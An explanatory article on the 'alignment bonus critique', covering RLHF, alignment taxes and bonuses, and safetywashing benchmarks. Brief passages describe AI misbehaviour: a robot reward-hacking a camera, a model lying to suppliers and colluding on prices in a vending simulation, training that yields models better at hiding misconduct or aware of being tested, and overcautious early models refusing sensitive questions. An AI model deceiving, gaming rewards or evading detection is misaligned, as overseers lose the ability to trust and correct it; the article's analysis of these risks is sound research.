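# The alignment bonus critique: whether safety methods that improve performance make AI developers complacent

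## The argument and the terms it uses

Some of the training that makes a language model safer also makes it more useful. The alignment bonus critique is the worry that AI developers take this usefulness as proof of safety. When a model follows instructions well, rarely embarrasses its developer and outsells its predecessor, its safety problems can seem mostly solved. Critics argue that developers then test less, release sooner and compete harder than the real drop in risk justifies.

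Researchers use the word "alignment" in several ways. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, define it as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. Others use it to mean morally good behaviour, or the absence of particular dangers such as deception and power-seeking. Alignment in the developer-intent sense is very close to usefulness, since a chatbot that does what its maker wants is a better product for that reason alone. But if alignment means the absence of hidden dangers, it can be very different from usefulness. The critique is partly a worry that people switch between these two meanings without noticing.

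### From base model to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, a neural network that developers have trained only to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. If someone types a question into a base model, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that base models are "difficult to wrangle because they aren't trying to help you".

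Alignment training is whatever developers do next to make the model act as they and its users intend, which includes refusing to do harm. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate those answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, an overview from 2026, describes the same broad sequence for recent models. RLHF predates its use in chatbots. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces early uses in human-computer interaction and credits a 2017 paper with drawing deep-learning researchers to the method.

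*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected human feedback. Paid workers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies, such as help planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one, which gave Anthropic examples to train against.

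The company used these choices to train a second network, a preference model, that gives any reply a score. In the standard method, the scores are fitted to match the human choices. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes replies, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Anthropic repeated the cycle about once a week with new conversations.

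The raters judge the text in front of them, so a flaw they can't notice doesn't lower the score, and a false answer that reads well may raise it. Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF into those that better methodology could fix and those that need a different approach altogether.

The effect of alignment training also depends on which preferences it uses. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, and Bai and colleagues found that models trained for helpfulness alone were far easier to push into harmful replies. OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 like this during development. Guest and colleagues relay the account of one tester, Nathan Labenz, who posed as an anti-AI radical and said the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, whom it named. Nobody claims that OpenAI meant to release that version, but it had been through a round of RLHF, and its readiness to do what users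 asked made it more dangerous. The term "alignment training" covers both the training that made the model so compliant and the later training to refuse requests.

### Taxes and bonuses

Researchers long expected safety to have a drawback, which they called an alignment tax. The entry *Alignment Tax* on the forum LessWrong defines it as the extra cost of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one, whether in money, developer time, computing power or lost performance. The cases it describes range from a worst case, where the tax is so high that the aligned system is worthless, to a best case, where there is no tax. This range leaves out systems that alignment improves.

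Newer papers often call the same thing a "safety tax". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an extreme example. A proposal to build only AI at the level of 2010 systems has a prohibitive tax, because stronger systems are so useful that many actors would keep building them.

Leike splits the tax into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. He suggests measuring the performance tax on a task as the percentage of extra computing power an aligned model needs, at the time of use, to match the unaligned one. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30% (Leike's own figure is 40%, which seems to count the first answer as an extra).

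An alignment bonus is a negative performance tax, meaning that a safety method improves a model's performance. The phrase comes from an April 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, whose larger models did as well or better on standard tests after RLHF, while their small models did worse. They concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without alignment training. AE Studio, a software company that does alignment research, later used a synonym in *The case for a negative alignment tax*. It took a favourable view of the effect, arguing that if the properties that make a system safe also make it capable, developers have a reason to avoid systems that are capable but unsafe.

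Alignment work takes money and time even when it improves performance. Leike guessed in his essay that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and he estimated that the first run through the whole process took about nine months.

Most people who care about safety would still welcome the bonus. According to the LessWrong entry, the researcher Paul Christiano saw two ways of coping with the tax, which were to find actors willing to accept it or to reduce it until they would. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise argues that developers are more likely to use a safety technique when it is simple to add and leaves general ability intact. Developers would need no persuading to use a technique that improves performance. The critique is that this convenience makes them complacent.

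### Where the worry comes from

The critique has no canonical text, but many of its ideas come from two essays that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote around the release of ChatGPT. *Racing through a minefield* (2022) argued that making a system safe enough to sell could take much less effort, and a different kind of effort, than making it robustly safe. A month later, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) told a story, presented as hypothetical, in which companies train away false, harmful and evasive answers. Complaints die down, and some observers celebrate that the market has taken care of safety, reasoning that a viable product has to be a safe one. Karnofsky himself thought this kind of training could bring superficial improvement and leave the big risks in place.

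Guest and colleagues use the term **false sense of security problem** for the possibility that alignment work leads the people who decide on releases, or society at large, to believe that the risk from AI is lower than it is. They distinguish several ways this can happen.

The simplest form of complacency is a mistaken belief about a particular system. In an OpenAI experiment, a robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people watching through a camera rewarded it when it seemed to succeed. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it was grasping it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. A deployer can be similarly wrong about misuse if users get around safeguards that seemed sufficient.

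People may also become complacent even if they judge today's systems correctly. Alignment work may make the risk from these systems very low with methods that will fail on stronger ones, and society may conclude that AI is safe in general. The example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which misbehaved in public in early 2023. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could probably have used RLHF to make it less blatantly misaligned. They also think Microsoft's failure to do so may have been good for the world, because the episode spread awareness of the problem without doing much harm. This view is striking because they support alignment research, but it is a judgement about one episode, and they cite no measurement of how opinion changed.

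They add "safety-washing", where a company does work mainly to look safe, and note that it is a particular danger when the same techniques improve both safety and usefulness. Partial repair may be a fourth route. A model that no longer gives advice on using viruses as weapons may seem safe to people who don't know that it still helps with other pathogens.

Guest and colleagues hold that safeguards should advance faster than dangerous capabilities, and their **relative progress problem** is that some alignment work could have the opposite effect. A more useful model earns more money for training the next one, attracts new investors and competitors, and can help with AI research. Alignment research can also produce ideas for building stronger models. One team said its work on handling longer texts would have been impossible without inspiration from interpretability, the study of what goes on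 inside a neural network. Researchers may present capability work as safety work to get funding. Talk of how dangerous AI could be may also persuade people that it is powerful enough to be worth building. Guest and colleagues expect the ideas from alignment research and the talk of danger to matter little at the margin, because so many people are already trying to build stronger systems.

They put relative progress ahead of false security in a rough ordering by expected harm, which they say is not rigorous. The alignment bonus critique links the two problems by claiming that a gain in usefulness gives developers a false sense of security, which then leads them to rush. Each problem can also occur without this link. A safety method can create false security even if it makes a model worse, and a gain in usefulness can speed up progress even if it misleads nobody.

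The 2026 personal blog post *Alignment and Safety Benchmarks are Cope, and Bring Complacency* makes a cruder version of the argument. It starts from Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6, which came with good results on safety tests. Andon Labs, an outside tester, then had the model run a simulated vending business, where it lied to suppliers, colluded on prices and promised refunds it did not pay. The blogger concludes that companies use the tests to excuse building ever larger models. The vending result suggests that a model can score well on safety tests and still behave badly. It is not evidence that anyone at Anthropic became less careful, and the blogger, who admits to being new to the field, offers no other evidence of this.

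### The five steps

Laid out as a causal chain, the critique runs like this:

1. Alignment training raises performance.
2. People read the gain as a sign of safety.
3. The failures that remain are harder to see.
4. People check less and release sooner.
5. Rival developers do the same.

Each link in the argument could hold or fail independently of the others, and a link can hold for reasons unrelated to the bonus. For example, companies may well rush testing because a competitor has announced a launch date.

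The argument first requires the aligned version of a model to outperform the unaligned version at things customers care about. It would fail if comparisons showed a net loss in the models developers sell. Less obviously, it would also fail if the whole gain came from the helpfulness data and none from the training to refuse. The product would still be better, but the safety part of the training would not have contributed to the improvement.

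The critique claims that people believe a model is safer because it performs better. Guest and colleagues argue that this is plausible because usefulness is easy to observe, through users' reactions and test scores, while a fall in the risk of rare disasters is not. Evidence that developers base their confidence on separate safety evidence, regardless of performance, would count against the claim. For example, two methods might have identical results on safety tests, while one makes the model perform better and the other slightly worse. If developers trust both equally, the bonus isn't what convinces them. The inference from performance to safety may also be partly sound, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is more aligned in at least one ordinary sense.

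*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* summarises a mechanism for hidden failures that the researcher Ajeya Cotra set out in 2022. When developers penalise the misbehaviour they catch, training can favour a model that is better at avoiding whatever they might catch, and the misconduct left after each round is harder to detect. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make this worse. An OpenAI researcher warns in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models will "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", and Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, argues that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. Evidence that hidden failures shrink along with visible ones would refute this step of the argument. The mechanism doesn't require a performance gain, since training that made a model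 less capable could hide its faults just as well.

The claim about checking concerns what developers do, so it has to be tested against their conduct, such as hours of testing, access for outside evaluators, the time between the end of training and release, and what a company includes in its system card (the report it publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and risks). Steady or growing effort as models behave better would be evidence against the claim. Less effort wouldn't prove it, because some relaxation is reasonable when risk has actually fallen.

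Suppose training cuts the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1% per deployment. A developer who then deploys the model twice as widely can expect the same number of failures as before, while getting twice the use. This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure makes an activity feel safer, and it may be a fair trade. A developer who wrongly believes the chance has fallen to 0.2%, and deploys ten times as widely, can expect five times as many failures as before. This is complacency, which means becoming less cautious than the fall in risk justifies. A developer might also judge the risk correctly and release the model anyway because most of the harm would fall on other people. Guest and colleagues call this case the dangerous valley, and from outside it would look much like complacency.

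For the effect to spread to rivals, one company's gain or its relaxed habits must change what the others do. Guest and colleagues cite press reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, declared a "code red" after the release of ChatGPT and turned sharply towards AI products. This shows a rival reacting to a successful product, but not that Alphabet thought safety was in hand. This step in the argument would fail if competitors would have moved just as fast without the bonus. The effect could even be the reverse, because a safety method that improves the product gives careless companies a reason to adopt it. In Leike's account of the market, a positive alignment tax, not a bonus, drives customers to less aligned competitors.

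### Two claims that resemble it

People often conflate the critique with the claim that alignment is hard. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values provide no fixed target, that nobody can guarantee a complex system will meet a target in every situation, and that well-aligned systems could still do harm once they interact with each other and with institutions. If that is right, anyone who thinks the problem is nearly solved is mistaken. But the argument doesn't establish whether anyone thinks this, or whether better performance is the reason.

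A person can also believe alignment is hard, benefit from the bonus every day and stay worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but says he remains very worried about future ones. He first wrote the piece for colleagues at Anthropic. One researcher's memo is weak evidence about a whole company, but it shows that good behaviour in today's models doesn't have to reassure the people who build them. The critique requires only that some risk remains. It would apply even to a fairly easy problem if a developer neglected it in the belief that it was already solved.

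The critique can also be confused with the claim that alignment research should stop. Despite his doubts, Großmann calls alignment an important form of risk control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he quotes, wants AI development to halt until the alignment problem is solved, which is nearly the opposite demand. Nor does the critique depend on the argument, made by some writers, that safety measures are harmful in themselves. Guest and colleagues call alignment work "extremely valuable" and want it to remain a priority. To counter false security, they propose outside audits, plain statements about whether a method will still work on stronger models, and keeping the ability to restrict or withdraw a system after release.

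## How alignment training raises performance

The claim that alignment training improves performance goes back to a few experiments that Anthropic and OpenAI ran in 2021 and 2022. They measured performance in different ways and found losses as well as gains.

### The first measurements

The earliest of these experiments began with a method that needs no training. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, put a long prompt in front of each request. It consisted of fourteen invented conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. A base model that has just processed 4,600 words of this tends to carry on in the same manner. The researchers tried it on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and their count is the usual measure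 of its size.)

To test whether the prompt affected ability, Askell and colleagues gave short programming problems to versions of these models with extra training in Python. The small models did clearly worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of every size, though changing the layout of the question affected scores far more. They discussed these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", so Anthropic was already using the word "bonus" before the 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues. Askell and colleagues also warned that stronger interventions than a prompt might still reduce performance.

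*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3, its base model at the time, with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, mostly for requests from OpenAI's customers. When the contractors compared answers to new requests, they preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3.

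A bare request puts a base model at a disadvantage, so two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before GPT-3's requests. With that text added, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT, but only 71% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

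RLHF did, however, lower GPT-3's scores on academic tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original next-word prediction into the reinforcement learning. The model then overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three. A heavier penalty for moving away from the starting model worked less well. It never fully restored the reading scores, and it made the answers worse by the contractors' standards.

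InstructGPT could please its users and still score lower on academic tests because the tests mostly covered different tasks from the ones users requested. Contractors labelled about 57% of customers' requests as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering, which are more common in academic tests. Customers would therefore have seen the improvement much more often than the decline. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT also took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks.

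Bai and colleagues published their results a month later. They started from about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, and trained models of the same seven sizes as Askell and colleagues. They gave each model seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, both zero-shot, with only the question, and few-shot, with several similar questions and their answers provided first.

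RLHF lowered the small models' scores on a wide range of tests. It raised the zero-shot scores of the 13 and 52 billion parameter models on every test except TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, and left their few-shot scores about the same. Bai and colleagues put the boundary between tax and bonus at about 10 billion parameters.

That figure is probably specific to their experiment. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the human feedback may have suited large models better than small ones, because it came almost entirely from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. They also formatted multiple-choice questions in a way that tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

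They then took models with extra training in Python and gave them the usual RLHF, with almost no code in the feedback. The largest model still got better at programming. Bai and colleagues stress that this gain, like the others, was modest. They got slightly better results by skipping RLHF and giving the Python model a prompt like the one from 2021, with a couple of coding examples. They also tried requests that contained faulty code, which usually lowers the quality of what a model writes next. The RLHF models did no better on these requests than the models they started from, although an aligned assistant would ideally write correct code anyway.

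### Where the gain comes from

Alignment training could improve performance by drawing out skills that the base model already has but seldom uses, by making the model better at working out what users are asking for, or by teaching it to do new things. The difference matters to the critique because new skills make a model more powerful than its base model, while better instruction-following leaves it as powerful as it was but much easier to use.

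Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It produced three more requests for stories, none about a frog. Given the same request, InstructGPT wrote the story. More than 96% of InstructGPT's alignment data was in English, so it must have learned its French earlier, when it was still a base model. The alignment training added the habit of carrying out requests.

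The test scores fit this explanation. RLHF improved the large models' scores on zero-shot tests, where the model has to infer from the question alone what kind of answer is wanted, but made no difference on few-shot tests, where worked examples show this. If the training had taught the models more facts or better reasoning, the few-shot scores should have risen too. RLHF only partly replaced the examples, though. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it closed a little less than half of the gap between the base model's zero-shot and few-shot scores.

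Bai and colleagues measured programming ability with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any one of k attempts works. If RLHF only made good attempts more frequent, the base model should have caught up when given a hundred attempts at each problem, but it did not. With the assistant prompt, however, the base model beat the RLHF model at many values of k. A couple of coding examples in a prompt can hardly have taught it to program, so it must already have been able to solve those problems under the right conditions.

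Bai and colleagues compared RLHF with simple selection in another experiment. They took a model that they had trained to imitate the effect of the assistant prompt, but not with RLHF, and used a preference model to pick the best of its 64 answers to each request. Their final RLHF models did about as well or better. They call the comparison very rough because the two sets of models came from different stages of the project. Still, it suggests that the model without RLHF could already produce answers of nearly the same quality, though perhaps only once in dozens of tries.

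They also found that, for much of the training, the preference score rose in proportion to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the model before RLHF and π is the model at some later point. The divergence measures how far the model's answers have moved from where they started, and is zero if they haven't moved. If training has shifted the model's probabilities by a small amount δ, the score should change in proportion to δ, because nobody had tuned the starting model to score well and there was room to improve. The divergence grows in proportion to δ², so the score rises in proportion to √D_KL as long as δ stays small.

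The straight line suggests that most of RLHF adjusts the starting model only slightly. Bai and colleagues speculated that training might focus a model on behaviour it already has while the line holds, and that new skills might begin where it breaks down. They called this distinction subtle and "perhaps ill-defined". A small change in probabilities could still matter a great deal on a task where one wrong step ruins the answer.

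These experiments suggest that new skills were a minor source of the gain in 2022. They are much worse at separating the other two sources, because following an instruction is one way of drawing out a skill. They also leave some of the gain unexplained. The contractors still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with its best prompt, and an overall preference doesn't show whether they were rewarding accuracy, reliability or tone.

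Later work has not settled how deeply alignment training changes a model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model testing, reviews the hypothesis that some kinds of training after the base-model stage change how a model responds, or whether it refuses, more readily than they change its knowledge and reasoning. The survey finds evidence for this in particular models, but no proof that such training changes only style.

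RLHF also made models worse at predicting text, the task base models are trained to do. Bai and colleagues tested their models on good and bad answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The RLHF models were better than their starting models at telling popular answers from unpopular ones, but worse at predicting the text of either. Few customers would notice, since hardly anyone buys an assistant to predict web text.

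### Helpfulness training and harmlessness training

InstructGPT's gain came from training for helpfulness. When a customer's request was potentially harmful, the contractors who supplied the training data put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues asked for truthfulness and harmlessness to come first only in the final evaluation, and they left teaching the model to refuse to later work. InstructGPT became better at following instructions, whether the prompt asked for respectful or toxic text. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked for respectful text, but much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked for that. Without a request for respectful text, its advantage over GPT-3 disappeared.

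In the tests by Bai and colleagues, the models that improved had trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their higher scores therefore don't show whether the harmlessness data helped, hurt or made no difference.

Their other findings suggest that harmlessness training held the models back, at least as assistants. When workers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred models without it. Some earlier versions answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution and recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data. A model can get a very good harmlessness score by declining to answer, which is easy to learn. And because workers in the harmlessness task had picked the worse of two replies, the data contained many examples of what to avoid but almost none of how to handle a harmful request well.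 The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness shrank as models grew. When Bai and colleagues increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold while training preference models, the smallest model's accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4%, and the largest model's by only 1.5%. Larger models may be better at telling dangerous requests from reasonable ones, and so have less need to treat both with suspicion. The researchers still expected the conflict to be real, and thought that "caution may cut into model performance on the margin".

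The evidence supports the first step of the critique well for alignment training as a whole but poorly for the part that teaches models to refuse. A developer who takes better performance as a sign of safety may mostly be seeing the effect of the helpfulness data.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

Much of the research since 2025 has concerned reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. These studies usually find that alignment training lowers performance. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers had made it by further training an instruction-following model on worked examples of reasoning.

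Huang and colleagues trained two versions of s1.1-32B for safety, each with five passes through 1,000 examples. One version used their own dataset, DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a brief, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other used examples from SafeChain, an existing dataset with long reasoning about each harmful question. They tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). They also asked the models 1,000 new harmful questions and used a separate model to judge how many answers were harmful.

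| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much better at mathematics and science, but also much more likely to answer harmful questions. DirectRefusal then almost eliminated the harmful answers, but the model scored lower on all three tests than it had before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced performance far less, but it also prevented far fewer harmful answers.

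SafeChain reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, which would have been a bonus, but Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three tests. Some of that loss is less certain because AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a fall from 40% to 30% means three fewer correct answers. The loss from DirectRefusal is too large and consistent to be explained by a small number of problems.

Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable, but their results on two other reasoning models fit that description less well. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's science score by only one point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples and they resembled what the model would have produced anyway. It also improved safety only modestly, cutting harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model, LIMO, lost eight points on the science test with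 SafeChain, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The design also makes a tax likely. The safety stage contained only harmful questions, so nothing in it maintained the model's reasoning on ordinary ones. Training on DirectRefusal may also have taught the model to reason briefly in general, although that can't fully explain the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another 2025 study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability. Companies don't necessarily train this way. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek's report on its R1 model describes a late round of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning at the same time.

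Researchers disagree about how general the alignment tax is. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. The survey cites an earlier study in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The most effective remedy in that study was merging models by combining their parameters into one set, but a slight loss remained. *EvalSafetyGap* is more cautious and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together in each case instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

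Much recent work tries to reduce the tax, usually with the goal of eliminating it. One method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the model learns to refuse. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes another, which teaches the model to reason about safety, selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. A method that eliminated the tax would give a developer a safer model that performed no better than before, so there would be no performance gain to misread.

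*Alignment Pretraining* describes a method that adds synthetic text to the base model's training data, so that the model is already more inclined to behave well before the usual alignment training begins. The paper reports a marginal loss of general ability, which the researchers hope to address with minor changes, so this result too is closer to a small alignment tax than to a bonus.

### When training yields a bonus

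Much of the disagreement between 2022 and 2025 comes from the choice of starting point. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as

Δ_tax = Φ(base model) − Φ(aligned model),

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests. *SAVeR²* instead compares the aligned model with the reasoning model that existed just before safety training. Suppose a base model scores 40, helpfulness training takes it to 60, and training to refuse brings it back to 55. Compared with the base model, alignment has produced a bonus of 15 points. Compared with the helpful model, safety has cost 5. Bai and colleagues made the first kind of comparison and Huang and colleagues the second, so both sets of results can be right.

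The measured bonus also depends on the choice of tests. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports the effect of a new safety method on four small models (2 to 8 billion parameters). All four improved on TruthfulQA, by 9 to 14 percentage points. On four tests of general knowledge and common sense, most changes were small and more than half were losses, the largest 3.7 points. Averaged across all five tests, every model shows a bonus of 0.7 to 3.1 points. Without TruthfulQA, three of the four show a small tax. TruthfulQA is partly a test of honesty, which is one of the aims of alignment training, so it is debatable whether an improvement there should count as a gain in ability.

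All of these models are also smaller than the 10 billion parameters at which Bai and colleagues saw the tax become a bonus, yet none had the severe performance losses that small models had in 2022. Size may therefore matter less than it once seemed, although the methods and starting points differ too much for a direct comparison.

Alignment training is most likely to produce a bonus when it starts from a base model that can do much more than it shows, includes plenty of examples of helpful behaviour, and is followed by a test that rewards doing what a user asked. A tax is more likely when the model is already a good assistant and the new training consists mainly of refusals, especially if the test involves long chains of reasoning. Commercial assistants get both kinds of training. A company that compares its finished assistant with its own base model will therefore probably find a bonus,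 even if the last round of safety training made the assistant slightly worse.

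## What a performance gain says about safety

A gain in performance is evidence of safety only if safe models show it more often than unsafe ones. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a new training method makes a model safe. The method would improve performance 90% of the time if it did make the model safe, and 85% of the time if it didn't. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The developer tries the method and performance improves. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the model is safe is now

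(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.51.

The gain raises the developer's estimate of the chance that the model is safe from 50% to about 51%. If the developer instead ran a test that 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe models pass, a pass would raise the estimate from 50% to 75%. A safe model is as likely to show the gain as to pass the test, so the test is stronger evidence only because an unsafe model is less likely to pass it than to show the gain.

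Gains on ten benchmarks may be only slightly stronger evidence than a gain on one, because models that improve on one benchmark tend to improve on others too. If each gain were independent evidence as strong as the first, ten gains would raise the chance to 64%.

According to the critique, developers treat evidence of the 51% kind as if it were the 75% kind. Nobody knows the real percentages. The closest evidence comes from studies that test many models for both ability and safety and check whether the scores rise together. This evidence is indirect, because the studies mostly compare different models, whereas the alignment bonus is a change in one model after training.

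### Safety tests that track ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They first calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the results that best separates the models. This sum is the capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation across the twelve benchmarks.

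Ren and colleagues then used Spearman's correlation to compare the capability scores with results on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if two measures rank the models in the same order, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer, and counted any correlation below 0.40 as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with the capability scores ranks models much as another capability benchmark would.

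| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
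| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Calibration error | Being as confident as one's accuracy warrants | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general ability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

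Sometimes the cause is in the arithmetic of the score. The Brier score is a common way to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and lower is better. For a model that always claims the same confidence, it comes to

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Only the first term measures whether the confidence is justified. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and assigns 60% confidence to every answer has exactly the right confidence, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that gets 95% right but assigns 100% confidence to every answer is overconfident, yet its Brier score is 0.05, which is far better. In the study, ranking chat models by Brier score gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. The calibration error in the table, which is a form of the first term alone, had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20.

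A developer who sees a model's performance improve learns little more about its safety from a better score on ETHICS, because that score mostly reflects the same improvement. More capable models were usually less safe on sycophancy and biological weapons.

A safety property can be real even if it correlates highly with capability. If a benchmark measures something worth having and more capable models score better on it, those models really do have more of it. Ren and colleagues accept this, and conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that bigger models alone won't solve. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

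### Measurements since 2024

The exact figures in *Safetywashing* come from models such as Llama 3 70B, which companies have long since replaced. The main update is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their designers claimed to measure. After eight benchmarks were dropped for technical reasons, those meant to measure the same safety property still often ranked the models differently. Rankings for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability, positively or negatively, than with each other. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

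BBQ is a test of social bias. A question might mention that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then ask who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Better reasoning can therefore raise the score without any change in bias. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

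They also found that recent commercial model releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results from BBQ's unambiguous questions as a safety measure, when those questions mainly test comprehension. This is the most direct evidence here that companies present ability as safety, although a company can publish a convenient number without being reassured by it.

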